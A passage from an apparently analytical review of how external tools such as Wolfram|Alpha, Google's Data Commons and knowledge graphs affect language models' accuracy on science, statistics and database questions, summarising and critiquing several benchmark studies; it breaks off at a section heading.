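In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (February 2026), Wolfram announced a product meant to work with any language model. He called it a "foundation tool", to match "foundation model", and called its method "computation-augmented generation". Unlike retrieval-augmented generation, which finds documents that already contain the material to be added, this method can use a program to calculate that material on the spot.

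In an example from Wolfram Research's documentation, someone asks for the 123,456,789th prime number, and Wolfram|Alpha computes it and gives the model the answer, 2,543,568,463. A search program could find that number only if somebody had published it. For a question about livestock, though, Wolfram|Alpha has to look up a stored figure, which is closer to ordinary retrieval from a database that experts maintain. Documents can also contain explanations and causes, which may be more useful for an analogy than any calculated value.

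Wolfram announced three ways to connect a model to the tool. The first uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside services. Anthropic introduced it, and OpenAI uses it for ChatGPT's apps, according to MacStories' *OpenAI Opens Up ChatGPT App Submissions to Developers*. The model decides when it needs a calculation or reliable data. Wolfram Research offers a free online version that handles single requests. A version that runs on the user's computer can also keep data from one step to the next and work with files, but it requires licensed Wolfram software.

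The second way, Agent One, combines a language model and the tool in one service, which developers can use in place of an ordinary model. In Wolfram Research's sample exchange, a user asks for a chart comparing the genomes of humans, horses and dogs. Agent One consults Wolfram|Alpha, draws the chart and correctly ranks the genomes, with humans at 3.082 billion base pairs, dogs at 2.445 billion and horses at 2.367 billion. The company describes the code that comes with each answer as a record that users can check, but the code for this chart contains the three numbers themselves, as the code for the beef map did in 2023. Users have to follow the links to Wolfram|Alpha to confirm where the numbers came from.

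The third way gives developers separate access to full Wolfram|Alpha results, facts related to a prompt, the output of Wolfram Language code, and code samples for a task.

The service that supplies related facts has some of the same weaknesses as the prompts in *KnowledgePrompts*. The documentation gives the example of how long a cheetah would take to run around the bases in baseball, which the service breaks into five smaller queries. Two succeed, returning a speed of 75 miles per hour and a distance of 360 feet, along with irrelevant details such as a wind scale and the light travel time over that distance. The other three are more direct requests for a running time, and they return nothing. One of these three queries includes 28 miles per hour as a cheetah's average speed, but the reply about speed gives that figure for a human.

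The language model therefore has to do the last step itself by dividing 109.7 metres by 33.53 metres per second to get about 3.3 seconds. It also needs the common sense to detect that the first query asked for an average speed but the reply gave a maximum, which no animal could maintain around three sharp corners. A model that can also run Wolfram Language code could at least use it for the division.

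The replies also contain comparisons. The distance around the bases is the length of an American football field including the end zones, and a cheetah's top speed is about 0.9 times the record for a human-powered vehicle. These might make a number easier to picture, but each compares two things by a single quantity, so they are not analogies in Gentner's sense.

A limit on reply length can remove the answer. Wolfram|Alpha's service for language models returns up to 6,800 characters by default. In the company's example, a request for the ten densest metals returns a ranked list followed by many other properties. With a limit of 500 characters, the list disappears, but the reply still includes a link to an image and the fact that all ten metals are solid. The first eight metals in the full list are short-lived artificial elements such as hassium. Their densities are theoretical predictions,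 but the reply does not distinguish them from the measured density of osmium, which is ninth.

Wolfram Research advertises "accurate computed results, not hallucinations". This fairly describes a calculation once the system has the right question and data, but errors can still occur in wording the question, interpreting it or using the reply. The company also claims that the tool often lets customers do the same work with a cheaper language model. Stephen Wolfram's announcement reports no evaluation, and his company sells the product.

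## Tests of GPT-4 with Wolfram|Alpha on science and mathematics problems

Davis and Aaronson wrote 105 new problems before either of them had used the Wolfram|Alpha plug-in, whereas Wolfram had chosen his own examples to demonstrate it. They gave each problem to GPT-4 with Wolfram|Alpha and to GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, an OpenAI plug-in that runs Python programs written by the model. Code Interpreter came out in July 2023, when they had nearly finished testing Wolfram|Alpha on the first two sets of problems. It lets GPT-4 calculate but has no store of facts like Wolfram|Alpha's, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much that data helps.

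Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had often doubted OpenAI's claims, while Aaronson was on leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI. Aaronson called the project an "adversarial collaboration" in *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, his blog post about the results.

### Three sets of problems

Davis wrote 32 "arbitrary" problems, which are tedious but mostly need only first-year science. He also wrote 53 "calculation-free" problems, which a person with a map or a reference book could answer without a calculator. Aaronson wrote 20 "motivated" problems that someone might actually wonder about.

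| Set | Example | Score with Wolfram\|Alpha | Score with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary (32) | What is the mass of the chlorine in a prism-shaped container? | 8.25 | 10 |
| Calculation-free (53) | Can two people each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other? | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Motivated (20) | How long would it take to send a human genome over Wi-Fi? | 14.3 | 13.8 |

Random guessing would score about 22.6 on the calculation-free set, and neither system did much better than that. Davis and Aaronson thought the sets were too small and haphazard to support statistical conclusions, and they did not think either plug-in was clearly better.

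The testers concluded that both plug-ins made GPT-4 much stronger. But they admit that they had run few tests on GPT-4 alone and had no experimental evidence for this claim, so the reported gain is their well-informed judgement.

Part of the calculation-free set allows a rough version of the missing comparison, between GPT-4 with Wolfram|Alpha and GPT-4 alone. On 21 of these questions, GPT-4 consulted Wolfram|Alpha when it had that plug-in, but answered without running any code when it had Python. Consulting Wolfram|Alpha's curated data did not raise its score, which was about 12 points with Wolfram|Alpha and 17 without any tool. Most of the difference comes from 12 questions about whether three cities lie in clockwise or anticlockwise order, where GPT-4 got 5 right with Wolfram|Alpha and 9 without. Guessing would get 6 right on average, so both scores could be luck.

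### Requests and replies that went wrong

Davis and Aaronson attributed many of the errors to badly worded requests and mishandled replies at the interface between GPT-4 and the plug-in. In *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think*, Marcus agreed that the plug-ins helped and described them as a crude version of the hybrid systems he had long advocated.

In one sorting problem, GPT-4 had to order 11 events by starting date. It called Wolfram|Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then gave up. *“Calculation-Free” Science Problems* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) includes the outputs, in which Wolfram|Alpha kept returning an earlier conflict between the French and English royal houses, dated 1159 to 1259. GPT-4 had accepted those dates in the previous problem. In the next problem, it used no tool and correctly gave 1337 to 1453. Either set of dates would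 have put the war in the right place on the list, so GPT-4 could have solved the problem with its own knowledge or with Wolfram|Alpha's wrong answer.

Another problem asked for the distance between two stars, of 5 and 10 solar masses, that orbit each other every four years. The relevant law is

a³ = G(m₁ + m₂)T² / 4π²

where a is the distance, G the gravitational constant, m₁ and m₂ the masses and T the period. With masses in solar masses, time in years and distance in astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun), the constants cancel. This leaves a³ = 15 × 4² = 240, so a is about 6.2. GPT-4 worked in kilograms and seconds instead, and got the correct distance in metres. It then called Wolfram|Alpha eight times without managing to convert the result to astronomical units, which takes one division. With Python, GPT-4 gave an answer in the right units but twice too large, because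 it had added an unnecessary factor of 2 to the formula.

Wolfram|Alpha could also cause trouble by being too exact. Aaronson asked for the probability that a random 100-by-100 grid of zeros and ones is invertible in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Row by row, the probability that each new row is not a sum of earlier ones gives

P = (1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … × (1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.289

On one problem, GPT-4 sent Wolfram|Alpha a correct formula, and Wolfram|Alpha returned an exact fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator and a 1,522-digit denominator. GPT-4 did not request a decimal. It gave the answer as a ratio of two enormous numbers and described it as close to zero. Davis and Aaronson still counted this as a success because the ratio comes to 0.289. With Python, GPT-4 requested and received a decimal.

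Aaronson's favourite of Davis's problems asks for the average wavelength of light whose energies follow a bell curve, cut off at zero. Wavelength is inversely proportional to energy, so energies near zero, though extremely unlikely, make the average infinite. GPT-4 set up the calculation correctly, received infinity from Wolfram|Alpha, apologised for the error and tried again. As Aaronson tells it, GPT-4 never considered that the answer might really be infinite, although the problem had warned that it was not physically plausible. But Wolfram|Alpha had reached infinity by wrongly estimating a quantity as zero and then dividing by it, so there was reason to distrust its reply, even though it happened to match the right answer.

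GPT-4 also made calls that could not have helped. It once sent Wolfram|Alpha the formula F = m × a, asked for F, and received "a m". At other times it did not use its tool when it should have. When comparing two bank accounts over many years, GPT-4 with Python tried to work through the years in its own text and got the answer wrong, while GPT-4 with Wolfram|Alpha wrote a short program and got the right year.

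### Misunderstood problems

Davis and Aaronson call repairing the interface a central challenge, but the labels they gave the errors suggest that it was not the main difficulty with the arbitrary problems. GPT-4 with Wolfram|Alpha scored zero on 23 of these problems. They attributed eight failures to misunderstanding the problem, eight to a wrong mathematical analysis, and most of the others to faulty formulas or calculations. Difficulty with Wolfram|Alpha's replies shows up mainly in the three answers that received partial credit, including the ones about the stars and the infinite wavelength. The labels are rough, but better communication with the plug-in would probably not have corrected most of the failed answers.

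GPT-4's clearest misunderstandings came in its answers to eight multiple-choice questions about what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. It never called a plug-in for these, and got two right in one run and three in the other. One question asked what an astronaut on the far side of the Moon would see when looking towards the Earth during a lunar eclipse. GPT-4 explained that the far side always faces away from the Earth, but failed to apply this fact and answered that the astronaut would see the Earth blocking the Sun. The Moon itself would block the astronaut's view.

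GPT-4 made a similar mistake on the Lake Michigan question. It treated the lake as a point and concluded that two people who each live 10 miles from it can be at most 20 miles apart. Yet it correctly answered the same question about the Atlantic with the Wolfram|Alpha plug-in enabled but not used, explaining that the ocean covers a large area. Wolfram|Alpha could have supplied the length of the lake, but only if GPT-4 had identified length as relevant.

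Sometimes GPT-4's general knowledge made up for gaps in Wolfram|Alpha. One question was whether any point on the Nile is exactly 8,562 miles from a mosque in Cairo. Wolfram|Alpha could not handle distances to a river. After six calls to it, GPT-4 reasoned that the Nile is only about 4,135 miles long and flows through Cairo, and correctly answered no. It got all five questions about rivers right in this way.

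### A newer model without Wolfram|Alpha

In September 2024 Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to think before answering. Without access to Wolfram|Alpha, it got 24 of the 32 arbitrary problems right, 48 of the 53 calculation-free ones and 18 of the 20 motivated ones. Better reasoning therefore raised scores far more than either plug-in had for GPT-4 on the first two sets, and somewhat more on the third.

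The questions about three cities show what had changed. GPT-4 had fetched their coordinates from Wolfram|Alpha and then claimed to picture them on a map. In the cases Davis tried, o1-preview supplied the coordinates itself and put them into the shoelace formula:

A = ½ [x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)]

Here x is a city's longitude and y its latitude, with west and south negative. A is negative if the order is clockwise and positive if it is anticlockwise. In whole degrees, Caracas is at (−67, 11), Amarillo at (−102, 35) and Quebec at (−71, 47). This gives A = −582, so the order is clockwise. GPT-4 had the same data but answered anticlockwise. It lacked a reliable method, and a table of coordinates would not have given it one. Davis points out that the formula would fail for cities on opposite sides of the 180° line, such as San Francisco and Tokyo.

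His marking was a little generous. He ran only three of the 12 questions about cities and assumed that the model would get the rest right. He also counted two arbitrary problems as correct despite describing slips in the answers. In one answer, a pendulum's weight moves down instead of up when the cord is cut, and the other answer is off by one. Marking these two wrong would reduce the score on the arbitrary problems from 24 to 22, which is still more than twice the score of either older system.

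The problems and their answers had been online for a year, so o1-preview may have seen them in training. Davis doubts that this made much difference. One problem offers some support for his view. Its published answer was too small by a factor of four, and he and Aaronson noticed the error only in the month of the new test. Davis counted o1-preview's answer as correct, and if he used the corrected figure, the model cannot have copied the published one.

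About ten of the 15 remaining errors involved spatial reasoning. The model answered the four eclipse questions about the near side of the Moon correctly, then gave the same answers for the far side. In another problem, it did not account for the Earth turning beneath a satellite. The model represented these situations incorrectly, and Wolfram|Alpha could have helped only after the model had described them correctly.

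### SciBench and prompts that use Wolfram Language

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) had found in a larger study, *SciBench*, that Wolfram's technology could make results worse. They collected 869 problems from university textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics and, unlike Davis and Aaronson, tested each model with and without a tool. The prompt contained a few worked solutions, and in the Python version each also came with a working program. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

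| Model | Worked solutions only | Worked solutions and Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.36 | 43.22 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.45 | 28.47 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.99 | 19.91 |
| Claude 2 | 15.26 | 14.92 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 8.40 | 5.14 |

Python clearly helped GPT-4, which supports Davis and Aaronson's judgement about Code Interpreter. But GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version, scored 11 points lower with the same tool. With only an instruction to think step by step, and no Python or worked solutions, GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.37%, almost as much as GPT-4 with Python.

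A tool can replace one error with another, as happened on a problem about how much energy a hot object gives off as blue light compared with red. GPT-4 wrote the correct formula without Python but miscalculated. With Python, it put one of the wavelengths in the wrong part of the formula, so the answer was wrong even though the program did the arithmetic correctly.

Wang and colleagues then replaced Python with Wolfram Language. Claude 2 scored 6.70 points lower than with worked solutions alone, and LLaMA-2-70B scored 6.17 points lower. They did not include GPT-4 in this test. GPT-3.5, which they used to classify the errors, attributed 46.9% of those made with Wolfram Language to turning the solution into code. Human checkers agreed with about four fifths of its classifications. Most attempts to write the code broke the language's rules, for example by using E, which is reserved for a mathematical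 constant, as a variable.

This result conflicts less with Davis and Aaronson's than it seems to. In *SciBench*, the researchers ran the model's program without giving the model a chance to correct it. With the official plug-in, GPT-4 also used E as a variable, but it received an error message and chose another name. Davis and Aaronson also tested a stronger model, which had the plug-in's instructions and could send questions in English. The drop in *SciBench* scores shows that 2023 models wrote Wolfram Language badly, perhaps because they had seen far less of it than of Python. It is weak evidence about the value of Wolfram|Alpha's data, since the problems mostly required formulas and calculation.

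### What a curated source adds to a model that can run code

According to Davis, GPT-4 could write and run Python without a plug-in by October 2024. Other researchers had already had good results with this method. On their project page, Davis and Aaronson describe a study by Kumar and Kats in which GPT-4 with Code Interpreter solved all 13 first-year problems in vector calculus and electromagnetism. Kumar and Kats ran each problem ten times and took the most common answer. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 also used code to check its own solutions, and solved 84.3% of a large collection of school competition problems.

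Python cannot fully replace Wolfram|Alpha even for calculation, because the model has to choose a method that works. One of Davis's problems is to find the probability that two random points in an enormous sphere lie within one unit of each other, which is about 10⁻²¹. With Python, GPT-4 tried to estimate this by generating random points, but it would have needed around 10²¹ pairs to expect one that close. With Wolfram|Alpha, it found the right expression, though Wolfram|Alpha could not simplify it. But choosing a method depends on reasoning, and o1-preview got this problem right.

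The stronger case for a curated source is its data, but these tests did little to test that case. Davis and Aaronson note that GPT-4 already knew the constants that the arbitrary problems required. One exception was a question about how many total lunar eclipses occurred between Jules Verne's death and Neil Armstrong's Moon landing (the correct answer is 52). o1-preview with thinking got both dates right, but then listed eclipses that it attributed to NASA and that bore no relation to NASA's list. A reliable table would have corrected this error. But GPT-4 could not answer the question even with Wolfram|Alpha, so access to a curated source was not enough for a weaker model.

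A program can also calculate the dates of eclipses from the orbits of the Earth and Moon, but somebody has to record how much gold people have mined. When Aaronson asked how the total weight of uranium ever mined compares with that of gold, Wolfram|Alpha returned no usable figure for either, and GPT-4 answered correctly from memory. A curated source helps with such facts only if its builders have included them and its search finds the right entry. The search can fail too, as it did with the Hundred Years' War.

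The models in these tests are old. Current models reason much better, so they would probably avoid many of the mistakes in setting up problems and wording requests. That would make a curated source easier to use but less necessary for calculation. None of these studies shows how much Wolfram|Alpha adds to a current model that can already run code. A useful test would let the same model run code in both conditions, add Wolfram|Alpha in only one, and use questions that require facts the model cannot reliably recall. A third condition should include ordinary web search, since a model that can open NASA's eclipse table and count the rows with a short program may not need Wolfram|Alpha for the eclipse question.

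## Statistical databases and knowledge graphs as sources of facts

Davis and Aaronson's problems mostly required calculation, so they did little to test the value of stored data. Google's DataGemma allows a more direct test, because its users ask for public statistics, such as how many US households include someone over 65. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected language models to Data Commons, a Google project that combines statistics from the United Nations, census bureaus and many other sources. It holds more than 2.5 trillion triples.

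### DataGemma's two methods

Data Commons accepts questions in ordinary English, as Wolfram|Alpha does. A program picks out the statistic, the place and the kind of request (such as a ranking or a change over time) from the question and fits them into one of a few query templates. A language model can therefore use Data Commons without knowing the names of its millions of variables.

One method, retrieval interleaved generation, checks figures as the model writes them. The researchers trained versions of Gemma, Google's open model, on about 400 answers that paired each figure with a question for Data Commons. Suppose a user asks whether the world's use of renewables has increased. The model answers with its own figures and writes a question next to each one, such as what share of the world's energy came from renewables in 2000. Another program sends these questions to Data Commons and adds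 the replies to the text.

In the published example, the answer puts renewables at "over 18.71%" of global energy consumption, up from "around 16.87%" in 2000, with a footnote for each figure. The words "over" and "around" probably remain from a sentence that had round numbers. This method can correct a figure but leaves the surrounding argument as the model wrote it.

The other method is retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches tables before the model answers. A fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 breaks the user's question into simpler ones. A question about renewables might become one about how their share of the world's energy use has changed over time and another about their share in each country. Data Commons returns tables, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, answers the original question with the tables in its prompt. These prompts averaged 38,000 tokens, and the longest had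 348,000.

### How much Data Commons helped

The researchers wrote 101 test questions, 96 of them about public statistics. The table shows results for the method that checks figures, counting only figures for which Data Commons returned something.

| | Gemma, 7 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Figures with a reply from Data Commons | 366 | 114 |
| Data Commons's figure correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
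| Model's own figure correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

Data Commons was right far more often than the models, but about two fifths of its replies were not correct. In most of these cases it returned a related statistic, often because it lacked the exact one. The models' own figures are also a weak baseline, because training had led the models to write more statistics, and the researchers thought the smaller model had become more prone to inventing them.

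When the prompt included tables, about 99% of the figures in Gemini's answers were accurate, compared with 39% without them. But the evaluators checked the figures in the first group against those same tables, so the 99% mainly measures accurate copying. Gemini also gave about 200 figures with the tables and only 28 without them.

Only 72% to 76% of the conclusions Gemini drew from the tables were correct. It sometimes left a country out of a top-five list or went beyond the data, for example by inferring from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families. Gemini had the relevant facts in its prompt when it made these mistakes, so supplying more facts would not have fixed them.

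The larger problem was coverage. Only 24% to 29% of the test questions received an answer that used figures from the Data Commons tables. The others usually didn't because Data Commons had no relevant dataset or Gemma had asked it the wrong questions. For the method that checks figures, the paper reports that Data Commons answered 23% to 24% of the models' questions, but the counts in its tables work out to 46% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one. Coverage is also much thinner outside the United States. All the researchers worked for Google, and they acknowledge that their own team did most of the evaluation.

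Google has since built a more general connection. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) announced a service that lets any compatible AI agent query Data Commons, using the same standard as Wolfram Research's tool. *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) announced a free version that runs on Google's computers. An agent can read a reply and ask a better question, which DataGemma's fixed steps did not allow. This should reduce errors in how questions are worded, but it cannot fill gaps in the data. Neither announcement includes accuracy figures.

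### Questions about a company's records

To answer questions about a company's private records, a model has to query them, which requires knowing what the tables mean.

*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance database. In one condition, the prompt contained the definitions of 13 database tables, and GPT-4 wrote a query in SQL, the usual language for such databases. In the other, the prompt contained an ontology of insurance, and GPT-4 wrote a query in SPARQL, a language for knowledge graphs. Software translated the SPARQL into SQL, so both conditions used the same data. The researchers ran the questions repeatedly and compared each result with that of an expert's query. The table gives the percentage of correct runs.

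| Type of question | SQL | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| Simple report, up to four tables | 25.5 | 71.1 |
| Calculation, up to four tables | 37.4 | 66.9 |
| Simple report, more than four tables | 0 | 35.7 |
| Calculation, more than four tables | 0 | 38.5 |
| All questions | 16.7 | 54.2 |

When writing SQL, GPT-4 invented columns, joined tables incorrectly and misread column names. For example, when asked for claim numbers, it chose "Claim_Identifier" instead of "company_claim_number", the column that held them. The ontology used business terms that people had already mapped to the right columns, so it gave GPT-4 more information as well as a different structure. Sequeda and colleagues concede that one could call the result predictable for this reason. They did not test GPT-4 on SQL with the same information in plain text.

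A test by the software company Cube suggests that such explanations help even without a graph. Three 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, answered 100 questions about a retail database by writing SQL. According to Cube's *semantic-layer-benchmark*, about four kilobytes of notes on business rules raised their accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points.

In April 2026 dbt Labs repeated 11 of the insurance questions with current models, running each question 20 times. The company sells a semantic layer, in which people define a business's measures and the connections between its tables in advance. Muller-Molina (2026) reports in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* that the best score with a carefully built semantic layer was 98.2%, while SQL on the original tables reached 64.5%. Muller-Molina's own company then got every answer right with PyDough,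 a rival product.

The rise from 16.7% to 64.5% with SQL exaggerates the models' progress, because the 11 questions appear to have been easier than the full set. On the ones that connect the most tables, GPT-4 had already scored 48.3% with SQL in 2023. That figure comes from dbt Labs and is reproduced by TextQL, another software vendor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70% on the same questions. The basic semantic layer scored zero with both models, because nobody had defined the connections these questions needed.

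All of these tests come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, who concluded that companies should invest in knowledge graphs, worked at data.world, which offers a product for connecting language models to company data. The vendors' results consistently show that a current model still benefits from an explanation of what a database contains, but they don't show that the explanation has to be an ontology.

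### Using the ontology to check a query

With the knowledge graph, many of GPT-4's errors were wrong paths or reversed relations. In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda (2024) used the ontology to find such errors. In their ontology, the relation "sold by agent" runs from a policy to an agent. If GPT-4 writes a query in which an agent is sold by a policy, a program detects the conflict and describes it in English, and GPT-4 rewrites the query. After three failed repairs, the system answers that it doesn't know.

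This system answered 72.55% of the questions correctly and 19.44% wrongly, and gave no answer to the remaining 8%. The paper reports a rise from 42.88%, but the lower figure counts only correct queries that passed the check the first time, so it leaves out any that the program wrongly rejected. The gain over the 54.2% in the earlier study is about 18 points. Some of that gain has little to do with insurance, since 30% of the faults the program found concerned the form of the output, such as returning an internal identifier where a person would want a name. The method is part of data.world's product.

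GPT-4 might also have corrected some queries if the researchers had simply told it to look again. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) included this control in a test of seven newer models, among them Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 210 questions about UniProt, a public database of proteins. A check based on UniProt's published ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the correct ones, hardly better than flagging answers at random.

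Most of the audited false alarms came from terms that the data used but the ontology did not define. An ontology built by summarising the data flagged only 3.5% of the correct answers, but also only 8.2% of the wrong ones.

A model corrected 28.3% of the flagged wrong answers when it received a description of the fault, and 20.2% when it was told only to check again. The description also led it to change slightly more correct answers to wrong ones, and the researchers could not establish that it improved overall accuracy. Part of the improvement in the insurance study may therefore have come from giving GPT-4 another attempt. The insurance ontology probably also suited this kind of check better, because it described only the part of the database that the questions used.

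Checking a query against an ontology can detect violations of the ontology's rules, but most wrong queries don't violate any. Orzechowski and colleagues give the example of a question about who founded Dublin. A query for people born in Dublin breaks no rule but returns only irrelevant names. In their sample of missed errors, most of the queries followed the wrong path through the graph or used the wrong filter. Nearly all of the wrong answers looked plausible. Retrying whenever a query returned nothing would have caught only 2.5% of them.

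Sometimes only the user can identify the fault in a query. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) describes a user who asked for graphclust's authors. The model looked for a publication with that name and found nothing. It then reviewed its query and judged it sensible, because publications have authors. The user explained that graphclust was a software package, and the revised query found the author.

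### Graph retrieval and document retrieval

Insurance claims and protein data are already structured. Much other knowledge exists only in documents, and a developer can either search the text directly or first turn it into a graph. Han and colleagues compared the two approaches on question answering and summarization, and found that each has strengths but neither is consistently better.

They also found that when a language model judged the summaries, its preference depended strongly on which one came first. A reported win for either method could therefore be an effect of the order.

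*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) compared seven graph-based systems with plain retrieval. On simple factual questions, plain retrieval did as well or better, probably because the graph systems added redundant or irrelevant material. Results were mixed for creative tasks based on novels. RAPTOR, one of the graph-based systems, was the most faithful to its sources, at 70.9%, but plain retrieval covered more of the relevant evidence, at 40.0%. RAPTOR organises text into a tree of summaries, so its score is weak evidence about the value of triples.

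These results make sense given how the two methods work. A text search returns the few passages closest in meaning to the question, which is enough if one of them contains the answer. It is a poor way to count, because missing a single item makes the count wrong. One of the insurance questions asks for the total loss on each policy:

total loss = loss payments + loss reserves + expense payments + expense reserves

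The amounts are spread over nine tables. A correct query adds up every record, whereas a text search would have to find all the records, and the model would then have to add up the amounts.

Structure also helps when the answer depends on a chain of facts. Pusch and colleagues give the example of finding researchers who cited a paper that implemented a particular algorithm. The documents may share few words with the question, but a query can follow the links between them. Databases are also useful for exact values. They can keep the figures for 2000 and 2021 apart, while a search program may barely distinguish two passages about them.

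A graph is less useful when the answer is an explanation. Text about why a farm runs short of money may contain a sequence of causes, conditions and exceptions, which a program can easily lose when it reduces the text to triples. Ding and colleagues hoped for analogies with this kind of detail, so the strengths of graphs in counting and joining facts don't apply directly to their problem.

### When a model misuses the evidence

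Retrieved facts help only if the model uses them. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by asking each multiple-choice question with five versions of a graph taken from Wikidata. One question is about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, chose the correct option across 4,028 questions when it always received material from the graph.

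| Graph | Correct option in the example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Euro | 60.90% |
| A necessary link removed | Insufficient information | 54.57% |
| Similar entities added, such as a former currency | Euro | 59.29% |
| Unrelated entities with many links added | Euro | 59.93% |
| Euro replaced with French franc | French franc | 42.38% |

The model got nearly two fifths of the questions wrong even when the graph was complete. Some of these errors may have come from excessive caution, because one option was always that the information was insufficient. The distracting entities did little further harm. The model had the most trouble when the graph contradicted what the model had probably learned in training. Rejecting the franc is the right response to a false fact, but the same habit would be harmful if the graph contained a recent change the model didn't know about.

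Retrieval also made some answers worse. Average accuracy rose from 55.41% to 56.81% when a program let the model answer from memory on about 12% of the questions, chosen because the model seemed likely to know the answers.

Pham and colleagues then trained a small network to mark the facts most relevant to each question. With the whole graph in the prompt, marking these facts raised accuracy from 62.76% to 69.02% on complete graphs but lowered it from 55.41% to 47.39% on graphs with a missing link. The remaining facts in the incomplete graphs were still relevant, and marking them seems to have made the model more likely to answer when it should have declined.

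Adding a separate estimate of whether the graph contained enough evidence raised accuracy on these incomplete graphs to 67.85%. However, about 99% of them contained the label "Unknown", which may have revealed that evidence was missing. The system also declined to answer some answerable questions when the graph was complete but included distracting entities. It is therefore hard to know how well it would detect missing evidence in ordinary use.

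### Training a model to search a graph

Another approach is to let the model explore the graph itself. In *Search-on-Graph-R1*, Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search Freebase, a large general knowledge graph. Its one tool returns all the links into or out of the entities the model names. To find the state capital where the major export is apple trees, the model starts from "apple tree", follows a link to Washington state and finds the capital, Olympia.

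An earlier version of the tool accepted only one entity at a time. Models often looked up only some of the entities they needed, such as a few of an actor's film roles. The new version accepts a list, which makes this mistake less likely.

The researchers first had a much larger model demonstrate the searches. It received the correct query for each training question as a guide, and they kept only the demonstrations that reached the right answer. After learning from these, the small model practised on its own and received a reward for each attempt:

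reward = format × correctness × efficiency

Format and correctness are each either 0 or 1, and an answer without any search gets 0 for format. Efficiency falls slightly when the model makes more searches than necessary. The three scores are multiplied, so a wrong answer gets a total of 0 even if the model made few searches.

On three standard tests, the trained model outperformed every compared system that relied on a large model without such training. Most of those systems used models of about GPT-4's generation, so a current model with the same tool might do better. The tests also favoured graph search, because the system received the starting entities already matched to the graph and the researchers trained a separate model for each test. Still, Sun and colleagues show that using a graph is difficult partly because models lack practice, and that training can provide this practice without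 adding the facts to the model's weights.

### The cost of building and updating a graph

A knowledge graph has to be built before a model can search it. In *Position*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) review the time and resources needed to build one with language models. One study found that building a graph took 10 to 20 times as many resources as preparing the same documents for ordinary retrieval. In another, GPT-4 needed 281 minutes to process a million tokens, about as much text as several novels. A newer method avoids the resource-intensive step of extracting relations with a language model and cuts the time by more than 77%.

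Updates can also take a lot of computation, because many systems rebuild the whole graph after a small change to the documents. This weakens one of the main arguments for a knowledge base, that its builders can quickly correct an entry. The review describes a method that adds new material to the existing graph and reduces update time by 95%. Searches can be slow too, and some methods take more than ten minutes on graphs with many links.

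Automatic construction also introduces errors. *GraphMERT* compares two medical graphs built from research papers on diabetes. The graph built by Qwen3-32B, a general language model, had a factuality score of 40.2%, while the one built by a specialised model with only 80 million parameters scored 69.8%. Cleaning raised the scores to 55.6% and 76.9%. The specialised model needed high-quality text and an existing set of reliable triples to learn from, so it reduced but did not remove the need for human work. *GraphMERT* advises against using graphs written by general language models in fields such as medicine and law. Qwen3-32B is no longer a strong model, and current ones may make fewer errors, but even the better graph would need expert review before a doctor could rely on it.

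Language models may be more useful for describing a graph that already exists. Orzechowski and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write ontologies from summaries of UniProt's data, with the names disguised so that it could not recall the published version. Each cost less than a dollar. When used to check real answers, these ontologies wrongly flagged 1.8% of the correct ones, compared with 16.8% for the experts' ontology, but they caught only 5.0% of the errors. Results varied widely for three other ontologies written with the real names visible, and one flagged 24.3% of the correct answers. A developer who generates an ontology this way would still have to test it on questions with known answers.

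## Knowledge graphs and databases for research ideas and design analogies

Research proposals and product designs don't have right answers the way questions about insurance claims and public statistics do, so someone has to judge whether added knowledge made them better. Tests on proposals and designs come closest to what Ding and colleagues suggested for analogies, because they supply structured knowledge of a field and check whether it leads to better open-ended ideas.

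In 1986 Don Swanson proposed that new hypotheses could come from connecting bodies of research that do not cite each other. Suppose some papers report that a compound thins the blood, and others that thick blood worsens a disease. Even if no paper mentions the compound and the disease together, a program can propose a link between them because both appear with a third concept. In *SciMON*, Wang, Downey and colleagues (2023) objected that a link alone leaves out the problems and constraints that scientists consider, and had language models write out whole ideas instead. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), systems of this kind first added retrieved papers to the prompt and later organised the literature into structures such as chains.

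### From a graph to a research idea

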